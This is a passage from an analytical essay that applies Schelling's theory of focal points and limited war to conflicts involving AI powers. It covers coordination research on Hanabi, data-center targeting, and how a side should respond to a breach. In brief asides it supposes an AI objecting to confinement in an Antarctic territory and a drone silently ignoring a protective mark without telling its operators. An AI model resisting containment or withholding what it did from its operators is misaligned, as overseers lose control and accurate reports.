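| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The strangers had learned the same game by the same method, and differed only in their random starting point and sometimes in the design of their networks. But each pair had invented a private code. One AI hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

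Hu and colleagues' Other-Play method prevents some of these codes by randomly relabelling the game during training. In Hanabi, it shuffles the colours separately for each player, so a code that depends on a particular colour stops working.

In a simpler game, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Ordinary self-play settles on one of the nine because it pays more, but a stranger has only a one-in-nine chance of having settled on the same one, so the expected reward is 0.11. Other-Play chooses the tenth lever because it is the only one of its kind, and earns 0.9. Choosing 50 from the numbers 1 to 99 follows the same reasoning.

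Other-Play also helped AI play with people. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play AI and 9.15 with a leading self-play AI. Serious mistakes ended 45 percent of games early with the Other-Play AI, compared with 85 percent with the self-play AI. The sample was small, but the people and the AI had not agreed on any conventions beforehand.

Later methods have reduced the problem further, though sometimes they make AIs play worse with their training partners. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) introduced a way of training AIs to avoid relying on conventions. Three-player Hanabi teams trained this way scored 20.52 with their training partners and 20.41 with strangers, while Other-Play teams scored 23.98 and 17.36.

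Other-Play also works despite some differences in engineering. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained AIs with 11 versions of it to play Yokai, another cooperative card game. The AIs scored 4.85 on average with partners from other versions and 4.89 with separately trained partners from their own version. The test excluded another 11 versions whose AIs did badly even with their training partners. More importantly, all the versions used the same basic algorithm. The designers of D and E would have to choose the same algorithm without talking, which is another coordination problem.

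The most recent progress draws on human culture again, through language models trained on human writing. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs to play these games and improve them through self-play. The programs achieved the best results so far with unfamiliar partners in Yokai and the cooking game Overcooked V2. In Hanabi, they did better than earlier methods when paired with one established bot, once the researchers had described human players' conventions in words. These results are encouraging for AI systems built on language models, but D and E have no such background.

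All of these games are cooperative, so a stranger has no reason to mislead its partner or hold out for a better rule, but D and E would have reason to do both. On the other hand, an AI trained by ordinary self-play has no reason to prepare for strangers, whereas the designers of an AI for war would probably train it against many unfamiliar opponents.

### Landmarks in mathematics and physics

Astronomers who search for alien radio signals face a similar problem, but with no shared culture to rely on. In 1959, Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed that another civilisation might try to attract our attention at 1,420 megahertz, the frequency at which hydrogen atoms naturally emit radio waves. Hydrogen is the most common element, so any civilisation with radio astronomy should know this frequency.

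In 2020 the astronomer Jason Wright described such frequencies as Schelling points and proposed others derived from fundamental physical constants. Other researchers have suggested multiplying the hydrogen frequency by pi. Each choice has a good reason and none depends on a human tradition, but there are now several. Nobody has confirmed a signal at any of these frequencies, so it is also unclear whether another civilisation would reason the same way.

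Schelling remarked that only mathematicians would expect to meet at a center of gravity, and D and E might be more like the mathematicians. They could settle on a limit that follows neatly from the layout of their power grids, and the people living among their data centers might not recognise it or know when they were safe.

Some of the lines that people use in war also have a physical basis. A shoreline separates land from water for any observer. A nuclear reaction releases millions of times more energy per kilogram than a chemical explosive, so D could tell the two apart without having heard of Hiroshima. But D might see the difference and find no reason to treat it as a limit. It could also distinguish people from machines and consider that difference no more important than the one between steel and concrete.

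There is some evidence that AIs can use physical surroundings in place of conventions. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained agents to align their attention on objects that stand out in a scene. This consistently improved their coordination with unfamiliar partners. However, enemies may lack the advantage of seeing the same scene. For example, D may know where all its own data centers are but only half of E's.

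### The rule that the occupant stays

Animals settle some disputes without human culture. In the 1970s the biologist John Maynard Smith and his colleagues used game theory to study a rule under which the animal already occupying a territory fights for it and the intruder leaves.

Suppose the territory is worth 4 and losing a fight means a loss of 10. If two animals that always fight meet, each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect (4 − 10)/2, or −3. If both follow the rule and each is the occupant half the time, they average 2. An animal that always fought against rule-followers would get 4 as the occupant and −3 as the intruder, an average of 0.5. One that never fought would average 1, so both would do worse than an animal that followed the rule.

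Both animals only need to know who was there first. D and E could recognise a similar rule, under which each keeps the data centers and satellites it already holds. But with the same payoffs, the opposite rule would work equally well. If occupants always left and intruders always stayed, the average would again be 2, and no animal would gain by behaving differently. Something besides the payoffs has to explain why the rule favouring occupants is more common in nature. For example, occupants may be stronger or value the territory more.

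The best-known example is the speckled wood butterfly, whose males compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor. The biologist Nick Davies reported in 1978 that the occupant always won, usually within seconds. When he led two males to treat the same patch as their own, their contest lasted about ten times as long. A province that both A and B claim as home presents the same difficulty. Later experiments by Darrell Kemp and Christer Wiklund suggested that occupants may win because the more aggressive males become occupants, so the rule may explain less of the butterflies' behavior than it first seemed to.

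### Precedents made during the war

Enemies that start with no shared focal points may be able to create some. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) studies strangers who want the same outcome and face the same choice repeatedly. Once their choices match by chance, they can treat the match as a precedent. Some players will even accept a worse result at first in the hope of creating a useful precedent. Similarly, D might leave a valuable target alone for a week so that E could notice the pattern.

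A failed attempt to coordinate can also help players succeed on the next one. Suppose two players must choose the same one of three unlabelled options. If they choose different ones in the first round, only one option remains untried, and both can choose it in the second. With only two options, a mismatch leaves none untried, so the players may keep swapping choices, like two people trying to pass each other on a pavement.

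In *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021) calculated how many rounds two players need to choose the same option. With many options, the best method after a first failure is for each player to toss a coin and either repeat its own choice or move to the other's, which gives them a 50% chance of matching in each later round. With *m* options, the average number of rounds is 3 − 2/*m*, or 2.98 for 100 options. If the number of options is even, no method guarantees a match by any particular round.

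This is surprisingly fast, but it only gets the players to their first match. A limit has to last, and *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996) argues that players cannot tell from a precedent alone how to continue it. Two players who have just matched on the left-hand option could both repeat it, or both alternate between left and right. Either plan would work if both players followed it, and the history so far fits either one. They need some earlier convention about what counts as doing the same thing again.

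Suppose E has struck none of D's data centers for a month. D could infer that E spares data centers, that E spares them only in winter, or that E is saving its missiles for a larger attack. People usually try the simplest explanation first, and D may too. But two AIs with different training could disagree about which explanation is simplest.

What a side learns also depends on which possibilities it allowed for at the start. Suppose D is certain that E will strike eventually, and puts the chance at 60 percent each month until it does. After ten quiet months, D's estimate for the next month is still 60 percent. In Goldstein's payoff table, to hold back, D needs to be at least 50 percent confident that E will too, so its 40 percent confidence is never enough. If D had instead started with a 1 percent chance that E would never strike, four quiet months would raise its confidence that E would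 hold back in the fifth to 57 percent, which is enough.

Experiments with people give mixed support. In *Compromise or Alternation?*, pairs with conflicting interests made the same kind of choice 60 times, and could compromise or take turns getting the better outcome. Even in the version with the lowest success rate, they coordinated in 87 percent of rounds, far more often than the players who had one chance in the X and Y games. Taking turns would be difficult for D and E, since a side that gives up its data centers this month may be unable to claim the better outcome next month.

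Repeated play helps some pairs learn to cooperate more than others. Earlier experiments, all with American university students, had suggested that people who play together repeatedly will almost certainly learn to cooperate. *Cultural impediments to learning to cooperate* (2018) contradicted this in a study of 122 high- and low-caste men from ten villages in rural India. Most low-caste pairs quickly settled on cooperation, but high-caste pairs were much less successful. Brookings' *Learning to cooperate and a culture of honor* attributes the difference to whether players took a loss caused by their partner as an insult. The high- and low-caste men lived in the same villages and spoke the same language, so even neighbours can interpret the same mistake differently. An AI might be more patient than an insulted person, or it might treat every loss as an attack.

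A fast war may leave enough time for precedents to form if both sides can see each other's moves quickly. D and E might complete ten rounds of digital attack and response in a few seconds. With 100 options and the coin-tossing method, they would have a 99.8 percent chance of matching within ten rounds. But if they had to wait six hours for satellite images after each missile strike, ten rounds would take two and a half days.

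The damage done in each failed round is a bigger obstacle. Suppose each mismatch has a 20 percent chance of starting an irreversible total war. With 100 options, D and E would then settle on one before such a war only 67 percent of the time. If the risk is 50 percent, the figure falls to 34 percent. With only three options, the figures are 87 and 67 percent. Shortening the list of plausible limits helps more when a wrong guess is more dangerous.

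A human government at war with D would have less chance to learn from repetition, because D could make thousands of moves while a cabinet discussed the first. The cabinet might have received only one report and know only about a single lapse in what D saw as a long record of restraint.

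## Setting limits in advance and repairing them after a breach

A wrong guess about the limit can do irreversible damage once a war has begun, so Schelling asked what governments could do beforehand. Adapted to AI powers, his advice comes to four steps:

1. Choose one limit.
2. State it publicly.
3. List or mark what it protects.
4. Keep a channel open that both sides will believe.

The choice comes first because a government that announces several versions of a limit creates the rivals it needs to avoid.

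### Announcing a limit to an unwilling rival

An announcement can help even if the other side rejects it. Schelling imagined two people in a plane who don't expect to have to jump. One says that if he ever had to meet somebody down there, he would head for the highest hill. The other thinks of saying that climbing hurts his legs. When the plane fails, both go to the hill, because each knows that the other remembers the remark and neither has suggested anywhere else. Schelling thought that even an open refusal might only prove that the listener had heard the suggestion.

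If A promises before a war to spare data centers, that may be the only limit either side has proposed when the fighting starts, even if B called the promise propaganda. B can change that by announcing a different limit, such as sparing third countries. A's promise helps the two sides find the same limit but gives B no new reason to keep it.

Schelling wanted governments to settle in advance who would send and receive messages, on whose authority and with what equipment, and who would take over if an attack destroyed the first choice, so that a channel would stay open. He feared that twelve hours of confusion about how to make contact could ruin the chance of keeping a nuclear war limited. He also recommended that they practice using mediators, since enemies will struggle to agree on one during a war.

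Another problem for A and B is that language models can forge messages. Their officials could meet before the war and exchange secret codes on paper, which hackers cannot steal from a network. A code would show B that a message came from A's government, though not that the government meant what it said.

B may refuse to prepare at all. Its leaders may not want to look eager for a deal, and Schelling also saw a strategic reason to refuse. American leaders were more willing to answer a local Soviet attack with atomic weapons if they thought the war was likely to stay limited, so the Soviet Union could make them more cautious by refusing to discuss limits.

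Suppose B would gain 30 points by attacking A, and that each side would lose 10 points in a limited war and 100 in a total war. If a war has a 70 percent chance of staying limited, B's expected loss is 37 points, so B does not attack. If preparations raise that chance to 85 percent, the expected loss falls to 23.5 and B attacks. A is then in a war that the preparations made worthwhile for B, and that war has a 15 percent chance of becoming total.

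But wars also start for other reasons. With these numbers, preparations reduce A's expected losses unless they make war more than about 57 percent likelier. In his introduction to *An excerpt from "The Voice of the Dolphins"*, Szilard questioned the merit of a strategy that makes war less likely but proportionally more terrible. Such a strategy leaves the expected loss unchanged, so it has no merit by this arithmetic.

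### Lists and emblems

India and Pakistan signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations on 31 December 1988, and it took effect on 27 January 1991. They have exchanged lists of the installations it covers every 1 January since 1992, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026).

India and Pakistan exchanged lists of their nuclear installations for the 35th time on 1 January 2026, less than eight months after they fought each other from 7 to 10 May 2025. Diplomats handed over the lists simultaneously in New Delhi and Islamabad. Rediff's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (2026) describes relations as still in deep freeze. The next exchange is due on 1 January 2027.

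This is good evidence that hostile governments can keep up such a routine after a round of fighting, but weaker evidence that the lists protect anything. Both governments would have had reason to hold back anyway, because bombing a reactor could spread radioactive material over the attacker's own people, a danger that a burning data center doesn't pose.

Anyone can find A's four huge data centers, so listing them as off-limits would reveal little. B would reveal more by listing its two hundred small ones. It could list only the largest, but A would then be free to bomb the rest. Either side could also put a command post on its list, and the other might stop honouring the whole list if it found out. If each side could list only ten sites, every false entry would take the place of a real data center.

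A drone or a piece of malware that has no access to the list could recognize a listed site by a mark on the site itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a digital emblem that would mark protected computers, much as a red cross marks a hospital. Researchers were still working on the technical foundations in 2025, when *Oblivious Digital Tokens* presented a prototype and security proofs for one design. The emblem is meant for medical and relief work, so A and B could not properly use it for military data centers, but they could copy the idea.

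*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), which considers how autonomous weapons might recognise protected people and places, warns that a digital mark would be hard to trust. B could put one on a drone factory, and A would find the misuse harder to document than a red cross painted on the factory's roof. A drone might turn away from a marked building without telling its operators. A's government would then not know that the mark had worked, and might conclude that it was useless. An attacker also probably won't check for a mark if doing so would reveal its own position.

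### Separate AIs, an AI territory and price lists

In a war between humans and AIs, the AI side may have nothing that corresponds to a civilian or a city. Goldstein proposes remedies, one of which is to keep civilian and military AIs clearly separate, so that humans could spare the civilian AIs in return for the safety of their own civilians. A hospital's AI, for example, would have to be unable to steer drones. Its owners would lose the convenience of using one general system for both jobs, and the other side would need some way to check that the two were separate. The plan also fails if the AIs that fight do not care what happens to the civilian ones.

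Goldstein also suggests creating a state for AI systems, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a war could be fought over its borders. An AI that kept most of its compute there would have a homeland to lose, and the coast would be an obvious border. But governments would first have to change the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military activity and new territorial claims. They would also be giving a possible enemy a secure base. The AI might object, since it would be easier to destroy in one territory than spread across twenty countries. If it kept copies elsewhere, a war over the border would involve only part of it.

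With a price list, a country states the penalty for an action in advance instead of relying on a line that both sides share. In Szilard's story, the United States is preparing to invade Iraq in 1970. Russia says that it will not fight there. Instead, it names twelve American cities and says that if American troops enter Iraq, it will pick one of the twelve, give everyone four weeks to leave, and destroy the city with a single rocket.

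The United States threatens to destroy two Russian cities in return for one American city. Russia replies that if both sides destroyed two cities for every one they lost, the loss of a single city would lead step by step to the loss of them all. It will accept the loss of one Russian city for one American city, and will answer any further loss by destroying exactly one more American city.

The two governments still have to decide which cities count as equal. Russia insists on counting inhabitants instead of square miles, and an institute in Vienna publishes the population of every city in both countries to prevent a dispute. A and B would have to choose whether to count buildings, chips or shares of compute. Two-for-one retaliation would also end quickly. If B destroyed one of A's four data centers and A destroyed two of B's, B would then have to destroy four more of A's, but A would have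 only three left.

Advisers in the story warn that if Russia destroys an American city, American voters will demand the destruction of several Russian cities in return. A poll then finds that 85 percent of those with an opinion want to destroy only one, because their own city might be the next one hit. Szilard invented the poll to make his argument, so it isn't evidence of how people would respond. Some officials in the story doubt that people would feel the same after losing a real city, but nobody finds out because the United States withdraws.

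That withdrawal points to another danger. A government that gets its way by publishing a price list may publish another for its next demand. Szilard's "prophets of doom" predict this, and they are wrong in the story only because Russia happens to want nothing more.

For data centers, four weeks' warning would save the staff. But A could also use the time to copy its models and move out its chips, so B's threat would put little more than the building at risk.

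### A strike on a power station

After an apparent breach, the victim should find out whether it was deliberate, say which limit the attacker crossed, reply in kind and in the same place, and name the line both sides should return to.

Suppose A announced before the war that it would not fire on anything inside a data center's fence. B dismissed the announcement but so far hasn't fired on anything inside one either. Neither side has mentioned or bombed power stations. One night, an explosion shuts down a power station that supplies a city and one of A's four data centers, 30 miles from the station. The data center switches to its own generators, which have fuel for three days.

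A's engineers search the wreckage while its diplomats ask B for an explanation. B will probably call the explosion an accident whether or not it was one. As in Payne's simulations, only the side that had the accident can be sure it was one. B's explanation is more credible if B also makes a concession, such as sharing the missile's flight data or halting launches of that type for two days.

Suppose the engineers find pieces of one of B's missiles, and A concludes that it hit its intended target. B may have begun a campaign against the power grid, or it may have been trying to shut down the data center without crossing the fence. A has 40 power stations, and B hit one of the four that feed its data centers. Before learning which station B hit, A would have put the chance that B was after a data center at 20 percent. A missile aimed at a random station would hit one of those four only a tenth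 of the time, so A's estimate rises to 71 percent. If a second missile hits another of the four, the estimate rises to 97 percent. Three days of fuel give A time to see whether that happens.

A must then say which limit B has crossed. If A calls the strike an attack on a data center, B can fairly object that A has moved the limit. A would do better to say that B has made the first physical attack on a power station, breaking a limit that both sides had kept without announcing it.

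| What A finds | What A says | A's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A turbine failed | There was no attack | None |
| B's hackers caused the explosion | B made a digital attack, which the limit permits | At most, a digital attack on one of B's power stations |
| B's missile went astray | B crossed a limit by accident | None, if B supports its explanation |
| B's missile hit its target | B made the first physical attack on a power station | A physical attack on one power station in B's homeland |

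In the last case, A should choose a station that also feeds a data center. B has two hundred data centers, so it would lose much less compute than A did. But if A destroyed fifty stations to even out the loss, B would probably see this as a campaign against its cities.

Finally, A names the line to return to, such as no physical attacks on power stations from noon on Thursday. A has to leave itself enough time to comply. If some of its drones fly for six hours without contact, one of them may break a truce that starts in one hour.

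Schelling thought a common limit was doubly difficult to find when the victim cannot tolerate the one implied by the attack. B's strike implies that power stations are acceptable targets and data centers are not. A could accept that limit if its data centers had their own power supply, but it has only three days of fuel, so it has to insist on the old limit.

### Small steps at machine speed

B might prefer never to commit an obvious breach. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling describes a child whose parents tell him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then starts wading, and at each stage can argue that nothing much has changed. States use the same tactic when they send a convoy or an aircraft slightly too far. They call it a mistake if they meet resistance, and otherwise they do it again and treat it as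 their right.

B could fly a drone over one of A's data centers, let another crash in the car park, and then hit a transformer just outside the fence. If B's AI systems divided the path from a harmless flight to a ruined server hall into 1,000 steps and took one a minute, they would finish in less than 17 hours, perhaps before A's cabinet next met. A's AI systems might tolerate every step because each was almost the same as the one before. They should compare each incident with the line that A announced, and regularly show officials the whole series.

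No state can respond to every small violation. Schelling suggested that a state could still discourage them by gaining a reputation for occasionally being unreasonable. If B gains 1 point from each violation and loses 10 from each response, A needs to respond to only slightly more than one violation in ten. But an AI system that followed this policy would sometimes respond to a real accident, and B might see the response as an unprovoked attack. The earlier calculation about false alarms suggests that the system would often respond to accidents if it judged many incidents a day.

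Machine speed also disrupts the procedure after a breach. A's AI systems can return fire within seconds, but satellite images may take hours to arrive, and an official with a paper code needs several minutes to send a message that B will believe. If each step happened as fast as it could, A would reply first, then explain itself, and then find out what had happened. A could put the reply last again by letting its AI systems shoot down incoming missiles at once but requiring officials to approve any physical reply.

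### Whether the enemy will understand

Critics of Schelling have long doubted that enemies understand messages sent by military action. Rosen (1982), in *Vietnam and the American Theory of Limited War*, judged the theory of signalling "a complete failure" in the Vietnam War. American officials often chose actions for the messages they would send. In 1964 Walt Rostow of the State Department complained that colleagues were thinking too much about the damage from bombing North Vietnam and not enough about the signal it would send. Before the first Marines landed in 1965, the Pentagon official John McNaughton tried to replace them with a lighter airborne brigade, apparently to show that the United States was willing to leave.

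Rosen's main complaint is that signalling distracted officials from working out how to win. North Vietnam may have understood the signals well enough and decided to fight on.

*Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) discusses a memo by Schelling that President Kennedy read during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Schelling advised that if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should choose targets to send a message to Soviet leaders rather than for their military value. The historian Francis Gavin objects that the Soviets might have mistaken such a strike for the start of a full-scale war, and would then have had a strong incentive to launch everything they had. Paul Nitze, a senior American defense official, thought that three weapons might bring six in return, then twelve, until somebody decided to strike first with everything.

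An enemy may also not think it is bargaining. Echevarria (2018), in *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*, asks whether bargaining exists if one side does not act as though it does. He points out that even in Korea, which Schelling used as a model of limited war, both sides treated the return of prisoners as non-negotiable.

These objections are strongest against graduated signals. North Vietnam's leaders had to infer American intentions from the number, location and timing of the bombing raids. A rule against physical attacks on data centers is easier to understand, because B only has to notice that A has not made any. B does not have to think of this as bargaining, as long as it sees the pattern and expects to lose something by breaking it. Schelling's Berlin memo fits badly with his own case for a limit of zero atomic weapons, because the memo relied on the Soviets to interpret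 one explosion, or a dozen, correctly.

The reply to a breach is easier to misread than the limit itself, because the victim has to choose a target and a scale. This is another reason for A to respond to an attack on one of its power stations by attacking one of the other side's, and to say publicly what it is doing.

Even a conspicuous act of restraint can fail. Rosen repeats a story from General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam. McNaughton supposedly opposed bombing North Vietnam's first anti-aircraft missile sites while they were being built, and Westmoreland mocked the theory that sparing them would signal the North not to use them. Westmoreland was bitter and seems to have heard the story secondhand, but the missiles did shoot down an American jet in July 1965. Even if North Vietnam understood the signal, it had little reason to leave its missiles unused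 while American planes were bombing the country.
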